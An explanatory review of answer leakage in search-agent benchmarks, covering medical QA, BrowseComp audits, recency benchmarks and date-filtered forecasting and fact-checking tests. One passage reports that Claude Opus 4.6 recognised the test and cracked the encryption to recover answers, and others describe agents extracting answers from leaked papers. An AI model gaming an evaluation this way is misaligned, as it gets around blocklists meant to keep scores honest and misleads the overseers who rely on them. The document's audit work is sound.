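| Gemini | 60% | 97% | 99% |
| Step | 9% | 92% | 93% |
| Valyu | 0% | Not available | 87% |

Gemini visited pages with the answers to 60 questions, but search raised its score by only two points. Without search it had missed three questions, so even a perfect answer key could have added at most three points. When a model already knows the material, leakage can be frequent and still barely raise the score. Gemini may know some of the material because it saw the questions in training, as MedQA has been public since 2020.

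The paper concludes that leaks can change how models rank. Its test doesn't show this, since Gemini beat Step by five points without search and by six with it.

The differences in leakage rate may come more from the search services than from the models. Wang and colleagues suggest that Step's search favours Chinese pages and so finds fewer copies of an English exam. Valyu's search draws on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. These sources don't include exam-revision sites.

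### When the search index contains the source

Valyu had no detected leaks on one medical test, but Wang and colleagues found contamination in most of the 100 questions they gave it from another, PubMedQA. The rate is given as 78% in the main text of their paper but 65% in its appendix.

An agent that types a question from *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) into a PubMed search is typing in the title of the source paper. *PubMedQA* uses papers whose titles are questions, such as "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" The title is the test question, and the abstract without its conclusion is the evidence. Annotators turned the conclusion into a yes, no or maybe.

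Jin and colleagues removed the conclusion from each abstract so that the test would require reasoning about the results, but the search also returns the conclusion, because PubMed displays the whole abstract. On this benchmark, an agent that finds the source has therefore nearly found the answer. In their study, a person who could read the conclusion reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for a person who saw only the rest of the abstract.

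Some researchers leave out the abstract on purpose. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes this version of PubMedQA as a test of whether a system can find relevant literature. For that purpose, retrieving the source paper is a success, but the score then measures search more than reasoning about evidence.

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) showed that scores depend strongly on which documents are in the index. GPT-3.5 was given the PubMedQA questions without the abstracts. It scored 36% with no documents and between 55% and 69% with PubMed, depending on the retrieval method. With textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls or Wikipedia, it scored only 22% to 31%.

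Removing PubMed takes away millions of other abstracts along with the source, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blocking the source. But the source abstract probably accounted for most of the benefit of using PubMed. The retriever ranked it first for 79.6% of the questions, and GPT-3.5 reached high accuracy with only the top result. Adding more results lowered its score. On MedQA, whose questions don't come from PubMed papers, the same index made almost no difference. GPT-3.5 scored 65.0% without documents and between 63.7% and 66.7% with PubMed.

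The jump on PubMedQA may also overstate the benefit of finding the source. Since 55.2% of the test answers are "yes", always answering "yes" would have beaten GPT-3.5's 36%. Some of the gain could have come from the model committing to yes or no once it had an abstract.

### CLEAR's audit of sources and answer keys

*CLEAR*, by a different research team (Wang, Zhao and Chen), checked separately for retrieved copies of the answer key and retrieved source papers. The team audited a medical question-answering system by hand and found no copies of the answer key for MedQA, PubMedQA or three other benchmarks. They looked for source papers by comparing titles and database identifiers, which catches an article even if it shares no wording with the question.

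The system's web search retrieved the source abstract for 42.4% of the PubMedQA questions. BM25, a standard keyword retriever, searched a fixed, curated collection that included PubMed. It found the source abstract for 55.0% of the questions and ranked it first every time it found it. The curated collection leaked the source more often than the open web did because the benchmark's makers had also drawn on PubMed.

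The leaks apparently had little effect on the scores. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the underlying model, accuracy on PubMedQA was 79.4% without retrieval, 82.0% with BM25 and 77.8% with web search alone. The gain from BM25 was 13 of 500 questions. The model may already have memorised many of the papers, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

The results on MedRBench are more worrying. This benchmark describes real patients from published case reports and asks for a diagnosis or treatment. With o3-mini, the system retrieved the patient's own case report for 60.4% of diagnosis questions and 75.0% of treatment questions. A case report normally gives both the diagnosis and the treatment, so an agent that finds it may not need to work out the answer.

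On the diagnosis questions, the system scored 82.3, compared with 71.1 for o3-mini alone. Wang, Zhao and Chen attribute the improvement to how their system weighs conflicting evidence. But if finding the case report raised the score by about 19 points on the affected questions, that alone would explain the whole improvement. They do not report separate scores for questions with and without the source, and even that comparison would not distinguish the effect of leakage from differences in question difficulty.

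Research on rare diseases offers a better check. Some diagnostic software compares a patient's symptoms with curated disease profiles, and the paper describing a test patient may have contributed to the profile of that patient's disease. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, used a "leave-source-out" control, which removes the patient's own paper from the profile before the software compares them. Wang, Zhao and Chen could do the same for MedRBench, since they already have the case reports' identifiers. They could remove each patient's report from the search results, leave every other paper available and rerun the questions.

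## BrowseComp: two audits that blocked the leaks and rescored the agents

Two audits in 2026 found the BrowseComp questions on which an agent had retrieved leaked answers, then blocked the leaks and ran the agents again. Nobody has yet done this for the medical questions. One audit found that leaks had added between 0.1 and 5.1 points to the scores of five openly available agents. In the other, Anthropic lowered two scores for Claude Opus 4.6 by about a quarter of a point each, one of them after a rerun. But blocking has no effect on questions that a model can answer without searching, which for some models is about a quarter of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions.

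### A filter on queries, results and pages

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger audit, which used a harness that filters at three points. The harness checks each query for words that identify the benchmark before the query goes out. It applies the same rules to the search results and removes known sources of leaks, so the agent doesn't see their snippets. When the agent tries to open a page, the harness blocks sites known to host benchmarks, such as dataset pages on Hugging Face and code repositories on GitHub, and any address that contains a benchmark's name.

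The harness also limits which files the agent can read, because search agents can often run code and the machine that runs the test may hold the reference answers. The scores "after blocking" therefore reflect both the web filter and the file restrictions, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

The researchers used two checks to find leaks in runs without these defences. A program first searched each trajectory for suspicious queries and page requests, such as addresses containing "browsecomp" or "huggingface". A language model then checked whether the returned text closely matched the test question. A run counted as a leak only if both checks flagged it.

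The second signal removes the false alarms that a simple address check produces. But a leak that matches no pattern never reaches the language model. The filter relies on similar patterns, so it would probably miss the same leak, and the score meant to exclude leaks would still include that answer. The audit is therefore more likely to underestimate the inflation than to overestimate it.

The paper's text requires both signals for a run to count as a leak, but its results table describes the leakage rate as the share of runs that attempted to access benchmark material. If the table includes failed attempts, the rate is too high and the average benefit per leak is too low. These errors would roughly cancel out in the estimate of inflation.

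### What five agents lost

In the Perplexity study's formula, the inflation is *p*(*A* − *B*), where *p* is the share of questions that leaked and *A* − *B* is the accuracy lost on them after blocking. The last column shows the result for each agent.

| Agent | Whole test, unblocked | Whole test, blocked | Reported fall (points) | Runs with a leak (*p*) | Accuracy on leaked questions, unblocked (*A*) | Same questions, blocked (*B*) | *p*(*A* − *B*) |
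|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.3% | 70.8% | 0.5 | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.021 × 25.9 = 0.5 |
| BigBang-V1 | 70.2% | 69.6% | 0.6 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.048 × 11.5 = 0.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 68.6% | 65.9% | 2.7 | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 0.093 × 26.9 = 2.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 64.2% | 64.1% | 0.1 | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.033 × 4.8 = 0.2 |
| Agents-A1 | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 0.112 × 45.1 = 5.1 |

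For Agents-A1, 11.2% of the test is about 142 questions. Blocking the leaks cut the agent's correct answers on these questions from about 130 to 66, a loss of 64. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and BigBang-V1 lost about seven each, and Apodex-mini lost two, which could easily be chance.

The formula matches the reported drops to within rounding for every agent except XYZ-Aquila-mini, where the two differ by two or three questions. This suggests that the researchers reran only the leaked questions and kept the agents' other answers. Rerunning the whole test would have added random variation, which could have hidden the three smallest effects.

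Rerunning only the leaked questions gives the agent a second chance on them. Suppose an agent finds the answer to a question without a leak in half its attempts, and in the other half searches on until it reaches a leak. Answers found without a leak stand, while leaked attempts are rerun with the same even chance of success. The agent would score 75% on such questions, although a single clean attempt would succeed only half the time. The blocked scores in the table may therefore still be slightly too high.

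Even so, the rerun measures the effect of the leaks much better than a comparison between leaked and clean questions. The table implies that DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 71.2% of its clean questions right, only 6.6 points below its accuracy on the leaked ones, but blocking lowered its accuracy on the leaked questions by 25.9 points. For BigBang-V1, the gap between leaked and clean questions was 17.5 points, and blocking lowered its accuracy on the leaked ones by 11.5. The simple comparison understates the effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because its leaked questions were harder than its clean ones, and overstates it for BigBang-V1 because its leaked questions were easier.

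Leaks also helped some agents much more than others. Apodex-mini could answer three quarters of its leaked questions without help, whereas Agents-A1 could answer fewer than half. An agent can also come across a leak after it has already found the answer. In one case Pang and colleagues describe, the agent found the answer in independent sources, then searched for the question's exact wording and saw a dataset record with the same answer.

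### The comparison with the researchers' own model

Blocking left the five agents in the same order, but Agents-A1 fell behind Glasseeker-9B, a model that Pang and colleagues trained themselves. Glasseeker-9B scored 61.6%, which is 1.8 points below Agents-A1's score before blocking and 3.3 points above its score after blocking.

The researchers have an interest in that result because they built the filter, chose the agents to audit, and present their model as the best of its size. Agents-A1's drop still looks real, since a loss of 64 answers out of 142 is far too large to be chance. The evidence on Glasseeker-9B is thinner. Its row has no leakage rate and gives 61.6% both with and without blocking, so we can't tell how the model behaves when leaks are available.

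Restarts raised Glasseeker-9B's score by 7.1 points, more than the largest leak in the table did. If the agent uses all 500 turns without giving an answer, the harness clears its context and lets it start again, for up to five attempts per question. The agent scored 54.5% on its first attempt alone and 61.6% with restarts.

Pang and colleagues themselves warn that restarts can make an agent look better without improving its search. Suppose an agent solves a question in a single attempt with probability *p* and runs out of turns with probability *e* (this *p* is different from the leakage rate above). If it restarts only after running out of turns and has *K* attempts in total, its chance of success is

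*R* = *p*(1 − *e^K*)/(1 − *e*)

With *p* = 0.4, *e* = 0.2 and six attempts, the score rises from 40% to about 50%. An agent that often runs out of turns gets more extra attempts than one that quickly gives a wrong answer.

Glasseeker-9B's lead holds if Agents-A1 also had five attempts. If Agents-A1 scored its 58.3% in a single attempt, the fair comparison is with Glasseeker-9B's 54.5%, and Agents-A1 is still ahead after its leaked answers are removed.

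### Where the agents found the answers

Agents found some of the answers in places that earlier studies had already identified, such as copies of the dataset and files in benchmark repositories. They found others in material that researchers produce when they use the benchmark. This material included logs of earlier tests, which recorded another system's answers and whether they were right, and published trajectories of other agents, which can reveal an answer and the queries and evidence that led to it.

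Research papers about search agents were another source of leaked answers. They often include a worked example in a case study or appendix, with the question, the agent's attempts and the correct answer. In two of the documented cases, an agent found such a paper and asked the page-reading tool to extract the answer from it.

These papers are hard to block. A preprint's web address usually identifies it only by number, so a filter that looks for the benchmark's name will miss it. Blocking the whole preprint server would remove an ordinary source for science questions. Pang and colleagues' appendix on these cases also prints several BrowseComp answers, so testers now have to block that paper too.

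One agent found a public discussion in which someone had reported a spelling mistake in a reference answer. It repeated the correction in its reasoning, but the grader still marked its final answer wrong. Retrieving an answer therefore doesn't guarantee a point, and even with the leaks unblocked, the five agents got between 8% and 22% of the affected questions wrong.

### Anthropic's corrections to Claude Opus 4.6

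Anthropic's audit measured only the leaks that had got past a blocklist. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp in two setups. In one, a single agent searched the web and could use up to 10 million tokens. In the other, an orchestrator without search tools divided each question among sub-agents, which searched, opened pages and ran code.

On March 6, 2026, a month after publishing the scores, Anthropic revised them because an improved check had found more leaks.

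| | Several agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Affected problems | 11 of 1,266 (0.87%) | 3 of 1,266 (0.24%) |
| What Anthropic did | Updated the blocklist and reran them | Marked them wrong |
| Still right after a rerun | 8 of 11 | Not rerun |
| Score before | 86.81% | 83.97% |
| Score after | 86.57% | 83.73% |

Both scores fell by three correct answers, but only because Anthropic reran the 11 multi-agent problems and marked the three single-agent answers wrong. If it had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong too, that score would have dropped to 85.94%, assuming all 11 were originally right, and the advantage of using several agents would have shrunk from 2.8 points to 2.2. If it had instead rerun the three single-agent problems and the model had succeeded at the same rate as in the multi-agent reruns, the single-agent score would have fallen by only about one answer.

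The eight successes also show that some leaks supplied answers the model could find without them. By the inflation formula, the leaks added 0.0087 × (100 − 72.7) ≈ 0.24 points to the multi-agent score. This estimate may be slightly low because of the second chance, as in the other audit.

#### Why more searching finds more leaks

An agent that opens more pages is more likely to find a leaked answer. Suppose one page in 40,000 contains a leak for a given question. A run that opens 100 pages has about a 0.25% chance of finding one, and a run that opens 400 has about a 1% chance. Several agents may also word the same question differently, which brings up different pages. Agents stop once they are satisfied with an answer, so the longest searches tend to be on the hardest questions, where a leaked answer is most useful.

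This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic's figures support it only weakly. The three single-agent cases are additional ones that its original check missed, so the full number may have been higher. If both setups were equally likely to leak, 14 cases would split at least as unevenly as 11 to three about 6% of the time. It is also unclear how much more the team searched. The limit was 10 million tokens for the single agent and one million for the orchestrator, while each sub-agent worked in a window of 200,000.

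In July 2026, Anthropic tested a pre-release setup of Claude Opus 5 with teams of up to ten agents. The ten-agent team scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 points above the best single agent. Anthropic then scanned the runs for leaks and counted every flagged answer as wrong, so detected leaks can't explain the team's lead. If the team leaked more often, this rule would have made its lead look smaller.

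### Why a list of addresses fell short

A blocklist contains only the pages that someone has thought of or found. Anthropic's BrowseComp blocklist for Claude Opus 5 has 14 entries, including the BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus papers, a news article, a page of study notes and two conference papers. Nobody could have guessed most of these addresses in advance, so Anthropic presumably added many after a leak.

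In addition to the list, Anthropic's harness blocks any search result or page whose text contains the word "browsecomp", whatever its address. This catches newly published papers and evaluation logs that name the benchmark. A page that mentions BrowseComp is unlikely to be needed for a question about, say, an obscure novelist, so the rule blocks little useful material. But it misses pages that give a question and its answer without naming the benchmark.

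#### Pages made from earlier agents' searches

Some leaks come from testing itself. A forum post, *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?*, quotes Anthropic's account of shopping sites that turn search queries into permanent pages, even when no product matches. The sites apparently do this to attract visitors who type unusual queries into a search engine. When an agent searches such a site for a clue from a BrowseComp question, the site can create a page with the query in its address. Search engines then index the page, and a later agent working on the same question may find it.

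An address blocklist can't include these pages in advance, because they don't exist until an agent has taken the test. Blocking the whole sites would also block ordinary shops that an agent may have good reason to visit. The rule about the benchmark's name doesn't help, because the query describes the subject of the question and usually doesn't mention BrowseComp. A filter could compare the page with the wording of the question, but agents tend to search for one clue at a time and in their own words, so the two may not match.

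The page usually contains a query rather than an answer, so the benefit to a later agent is unclear. A query can reveal how an earlier agent broke the question into parts, or the name of a candidate it wanted to check. That could save or waste the later agent's time, depending on how good the guess was. The post compares this to ants following other ants' scent trails, which biologists call stigmergy, and proposes testing whether agents that find these pages settle on the same line of search more quickly. In the comments, one reader asks how an agent would use the knowledge that another agent had run the same search. So far there is no measured effect on scores.

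If there is an effect, it should grow, because every run can leave more pages behind. The post suggests that testers could check a benchmark's questions against such sites before release to establish a baseline, then watch for new pages. They could also route searches through an environment that doesn't write anything to the public web.

A model can also get around a blocklist on its own initiative. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and recovered its answers in two of the 1,266 problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*.

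### Answers the models already knew

Even a perfect filter would not remove what a model already knows. Researchers measure this knowledge with a closed-book test, in which the model answers the same questions without search. The results vary greatly, partly because the test conditions differ.

| Model | Condition | BrowseComp questions answered without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One turn | Up to 28% |
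| Open models based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One turn | 1.5% on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No step-by-step reasoning | 24.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | At least one of four tries correct | 44.5% |

The first two figures come from Pang and colleagues, the third from Anthropic in April 2026, and the last from *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which also introduced a new benchmark. MiniMax's figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it counts questions answered correctly in at least one of four tries. Its average on a single try could be as low as about 11%, if it got each of those questions right only once.

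A correct closed-book answer doesn't prove that the model memorised the benchmark. Pang and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's result to its broad knowledge, which lets it think of candidates that fit some of the clues. But Anthropic warns that BrowseComp answers have leaked online and have probably entered Claude's training data. When Anthropic counted only transcripts of at most 5,000 tokens, Claude Mythos Preview's figure fell from 24.0% to 15.1%. In some of the longer transcripts, the model worked through possible answers from what it knew, which doesn't require a memorised answer.

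Anthropic considers 15.1% a better upper limit on memorisation. This is a sensible estimate but not a strict limit, because a model can also recall a memorised answer at the end of a long transcript.

Subtracting 24 points from the model's 86.9% score with search would also be wrong, because a model can often find by searching what it could also have answered from memory. If Claude Mythos Preview used search and still got right every question it had answered correctly from memory, it must have solved about 83% of the others. Leaving out the questions it already knew would then lower its score by only about four points.

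An agent's prior knowledge can still change what the test measures. An agent that starts with the right candidate needs only a search or two to confirm it, rather than having to find it. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model it examined, more than half of the queries relied on information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a page it had retrieved.

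The researchers then took the fixed corpus of BrowseComp-Plus, removed every document that supported the right answers, and let six models search what was left. On average, the models answered 6.2% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries, compared with 26.1% when they couldn't search at all. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models apparently abandoned correct guesses they couldn't confirm. Some of the remaining documents looked relevant but didn't support the right answer, and these may have misled the models.

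This result suggests that rerunning an agent with leaks blocked can exaggerate how much the leaks helped. If the filter also removes ordinary evidence, the agent may give up an answer it already knew, which lowers its score further. The effect should be much smaller in the two BrowseComp audits, because their filters removed certain sites and pages and left most of the supporting evidence in place.

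### Questions about the last 90 days

*LiveBrowseComp* tries to remove the advantage of prior knowledge by asking about facts too recent for a model to have learned. Each of its 335 questions depends on information published within the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark, which they released in May 2026. They took starting points for the questions from six regularly updated databases covering news, films, video games, sports, software vulnerabilities and earthquakes. They kept only obscure events because a model might quickly learn about famous ones.

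Human annotators wrote the questions. Three other people tried to solve each question by searching, and the researchers dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. The checkers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent evidence, and a question failed the recency test if those pages were enough to answer it.

Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% of the 335 questions correctly. The researchers report that scores with search were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, but in their detailed results, which average four runs, the drops range from 13.8 to 35.8 points. Nine of the 11 models dropped by at least 25 points.

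| Model | BrowseComp | *LiveBrowseComp* | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
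| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The researchers argue that the fall comes from the loss of prior knowledge. Their best evidence is a test with people, who solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of those from *LiveBrowseComp*, in similar amounts of time. If the new questions were harder to research, people should have done worse on them too.

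Prior knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the drop. In closed-book tests with four tries, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly and Kimi K2.5 answered 19.7%, yet their scores fell by nearly the same amount. Obscure new pages may be harder for an agent's search tool to find or read, even if a person with a browser can do both. BrowseComp scores may also include answers that agents retrieved from the web, whereas a new benchmark has had little time to leak.

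The rankings changed less than the scores. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth, but Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the top three places on both benchmarks. The harness also has a large effect on scores. With Pang and colleagues' harness, which can summarise an agent's history when it grows too long, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 48.1% on *LiveBrowseComp*, almost ten points higher than in the original test.

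Using recent facts protects the benchmark only temporarily. The researchers published the questions on Hugging Face and printed two of them with their answers in the paper, so search agents can now find copies. Newer models may also have learned the underlying facts. Claude Opus 5, for example, has training data up to May 2026, the month the benchmark appeared. Testing each new model closed-book, without search, would show whether the questions still work.

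## Past events and checked claims: when the filter itself leaks

The BrowseComp audits used filters in the search tools to remove leaks. Forecasting and fact-checking tests have relied on such filters for years, and the filters often let answers through. In forecasting tests, an agent predicts an event that has already happened, so its searches must return only pages from before the event. In fact-checking tests, it judges a claim that professionals have already checked, so its searches must leave out their verdict. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that date-filtered Google searches still revealed the outcome for 41% of its forecasting questions.

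### Predicting events that have already happened

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, but that can take months or years. Researchers often run a backtest instead, in which they pick a past date, give the agent only information available then, and ask about something that happened later. To keep later news out, most use a date filter such as Google's "before:" operator, which is meant to return only pages published before a given day. Han and colleagues used a similar cutoff in one of their five search settings. *TimeSeek* (2026), which compared ten models on 150 prediction markets, also used date-filtered search.

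A backtest can give away an answer before the agent searches, and no search filter can prevent that. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. An agent that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could have graded that answer yet. The paper reports that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for similar reasons.

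### An audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

El Lahib and colleagues collected 393 questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site, with outcomes from 2021 to 2025. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries. The researchers ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo, limited the results to pages from before the day the question opened, and fetched about 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo.

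A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then read each page together with the question, its outcome and the cutoff date, and scored the page from 0 to 4. A page scored 0 if it contained nothing from after the cutoff that was relevant to the question, and 4 if it revealed the answer. Suppose the question is whether two countries will ratify a treaty. A page scores 0 if its only content from after the cutoff is a copyright notice. It scores 3 if it shows that one country has ratified the treaty, because that settles half the question.

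| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic (score 1 or higher) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint (2 or higher) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Strong evidence (3 or higher) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all the pages contained some later information. On Google, the share was 46% for questions that opened in 2021 and 27% for those from 2025, probably because the older pages had more time to change.

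An agent that opens only a few pages runs a smaller risk than the table suggests. The researchers further examined 93 questions with leaked answers and found that an average of 2.6 pages per question revealed the answer. An agent that opened ten of 100 pages at random would open one of these at most about a quarter of the time. Real agents choose the pages that look most relevant, so their risk is probably higher.

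Scoring 100 pages per question also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200, about 39% of questions would seem to have a leaked answer through error alone. The judge matched human scores on 76.1% of 134 pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same score. But the researchers had used those pages while refining the judge's instructions, and 134 pages are too few to rule out such a low error rate. The 41% is therefore less certain than it looks, although the individual cases they describe leave little doubt that date filters leak.

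### What the leaked pages did to the forecasts

The researchers measured forecasts with the Brier score. If *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

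All 93 questions were yes-or-no and came from 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's knowledge cutoff. The model forecast the answers after reading different groups of pages from the Google audit.

| What the model read | Pages per question | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.244 |
| Pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages scored 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Pages scored 3 or 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
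| Pages scored 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The clean pages hardly helped, while the leaked ones roughly halved the error. Pages that give the answer should bring the score close to zero, and the median with those pages was 0.014. The mean was much higher because the model still got some questions badly wrong. El Lahib and colleagues think it sometimes misread a single source. The judge may also have given a 4 to some pages that didn't contain the answer.

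Leaks would improve scores less in an ordinary backtest, because this experiment used only questions with a leaked answer and removed the clean pages that would normally surround the leak. If 41% of the questions in a test each improved by 0.134, the overall score would fall by about 0.055, from 0.24 to 0.19. Even that may overstate the effect, because the judge knew each outcome and may have favoured pages that happened to point the right way, which would help a forecaster even without any later information.

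### How later information gets past a date filter

One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date filter had the right publication dates for two pages, but it let them through with content added later. One was a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. The other was a 2016 article whose main text contained nothing new, but a list of related articles on the same page included one that reported a launch in December 2023.

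The date given on the page itself can also be wrong, so a harness that checks it can still miss leaks. For a question about whether another state would join NATO, the filter returned a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A page can also leak an answer by leaving something out. A CNN timeline of the conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether one would break out by 2024.

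Search engines probably also use later information to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020, they got pages about US politics, although the date had no special link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology. Even if every page in such a list were old, the agent could still infer from the order what later became important. Nobody has the old rankings to compare, so this effect has not been confirmed. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a simple keyword ranker or an older model to choose the pages, but the agent might then find much less.

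### How much of a forecast rests on leaked facts

A leaked page matters only if the agent uses it. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, therefore split each forecast's written reasoning into separate claims and looked up when each one became public. To find out how much a claim mattered, they had the model forecast again with different subsets of the claims. A claim's Shapley value, φ*ᵢ*, is the average change in the forecast when that claim is added. The leakage rate is then the leaked share of the total influence:

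Leakage = Σ |φ*ᵢ*| ℓ*ᵢ* / Σ |φ*ᵢ*|

Here ℓ*ᵢ* is 1 if the claim became public after the cutoff and 0 otherwise. If three claims have influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first is leaked, the rate is 60%.

Three models were tested on 827 questions about events that happened after their training data ended, so they couldn't have memorised the outcomes. Without search, the leakage rate was 0.2% to 0.6%. With Perplexity's search, limited by date, it was 16.7% to 18.5%, so nearly all the leakage came through the date filter.

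For older events, a model can also remember the outcome, and a date rule in the prompt did not reliably stop it from using that knowledge. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had to estimate basketball players' salaries without search, using only what people knew before each contract. Leaked claims still accounted for 58.5% of the influence on its estimates.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, gives a much lower estimate of leakage. A judge model found later knowledge in about 1.65% of the system's search results, and removing the affected forecasts made no material difference to its score. That judge read search snippets and the passages that the forecaster cited, while El Lahib and colleagues' judge read text from the whole page and so had more chances to find updates and sidebars. The stable score doesn't prove that the leaks were harmless, because removing forecasts also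 changes the mix of questions, as it did in the survey audits.

### Hiding the fact-checkers' verdict

In fact-checking tests, the source article is usually a published verdict from an organisation such as PolitiFact or Snopes. In *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025), GPT-3.5 classified 54% of claims correctly when given evidence from the web, and 62% when given the fact-checkers' own justification for their verdicts.

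QuanTemp++, a benchmark by V and colleagues, has about 15,000 claims involving numbers. To keep out the verdicts, they removed results from more than 150 fact-checking sites. They also added "before:" to each query to exclude pages published after the claim. But they had a language model write the queries from the fact-checkers' articles, so those articles still guided the search for evidence even though the filter kept them out of the results. V and colleagues point out that such queries wouldn't be available in a real test, and they trained a smaller model to write queries from the claim alone.

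Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *RW-Post*, tested systems on social media posts that Snopes had checked. They dropped any search result whose address contained a listed string, such as "snopes", "politifact" or "factcheck". This also removes a newspaper's own fact-checking section if its address contains one of these strings, but it misses a verdict that another site has reprinted under an ordinary headline. The list also includes "opensecrets". OpenSecrets publishes data on money in US politics, so the filter removes an obvious source for claims about campaign donations.

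The researchers also excluded pages published on or after the date of the fact-check. They discarded posts whose images carried a stamp such as "fake", which no address filter would have caught.

The evidence fact-checkers collect can raise a score by far more than the eight points in the GPT-3.5 test. On *RW-Post*, GPT-4o-mini got 30.6% of cases right from the text of the post alone and 84.5% when it also had evidence taken from the Snopes articles. A search agent built on the same model got 57.8% right when it searched the filtered web. Some of the extracted evidence may have hinted at the verdict, but the gap suggests that a leaked article could raise a score considerably.

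#### The claims with no evidence left

In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) collected 17,856 claims from PolitiFact. They excluded well-known US fact-checking sites and added a keyword filter that removed any search snippet with words such as "PolitiFact", "fact-check" or "debunk". The filter can catch a verdict on any site, but it also removes a news report that only quotes a politician complaining about fact-checkers.

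These restrictions left 667 claims, or 3.7%, with no evidence. They probably affected more claims than that, because others may have lost their best source and kept a few poor ones.

Even so, the filter let answers through. The researchers give the example of a claim in a June 2017 *New York Times* editorial that a map from Sarah Palin's political committee had incited a shooting. The three search results they print date from two months to more than four years after the editorial. One reports that the newspaper had issued a correction about the supposed link. This result contains none of the banned words and doesn't come from a fact-checking site, but it nearly settles the claim. The model mentioned the correction in its reasoning and gave the right verdict.

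### Evidence from after the claim

In April 2020, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, and in May 2021 it allowed them again because the idea had gained serious attention. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, use this case to argue that tests should judge a fact-checker on what it could have known when the claim was made. They measured how later knowledge gets in through retrieved pages and through the model's memory.

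To study retrieved pages, they used AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims with evidence from the web. They worked out publication dates from web addresses and page data. Qwen3-14B then judged each claim twice, once with all the evidence and once with only the pages they could date to before the claim. The differences in the table were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Claims | Number | Accuracy with earlier pages only | Accuracy with the full pool | Difference (points) |
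|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some earlier pages found | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | +3.1 |
| No earlier pages found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | +9.0 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | +6.3 |

Later evidence doesn't explain all 6.3 points. For 54% of the claims, the researchers couldn't date any page to before the claim, so the model had nothing to read in the first condition. Some of the pages it gained in the second condition may have been old but lacked a usable date.

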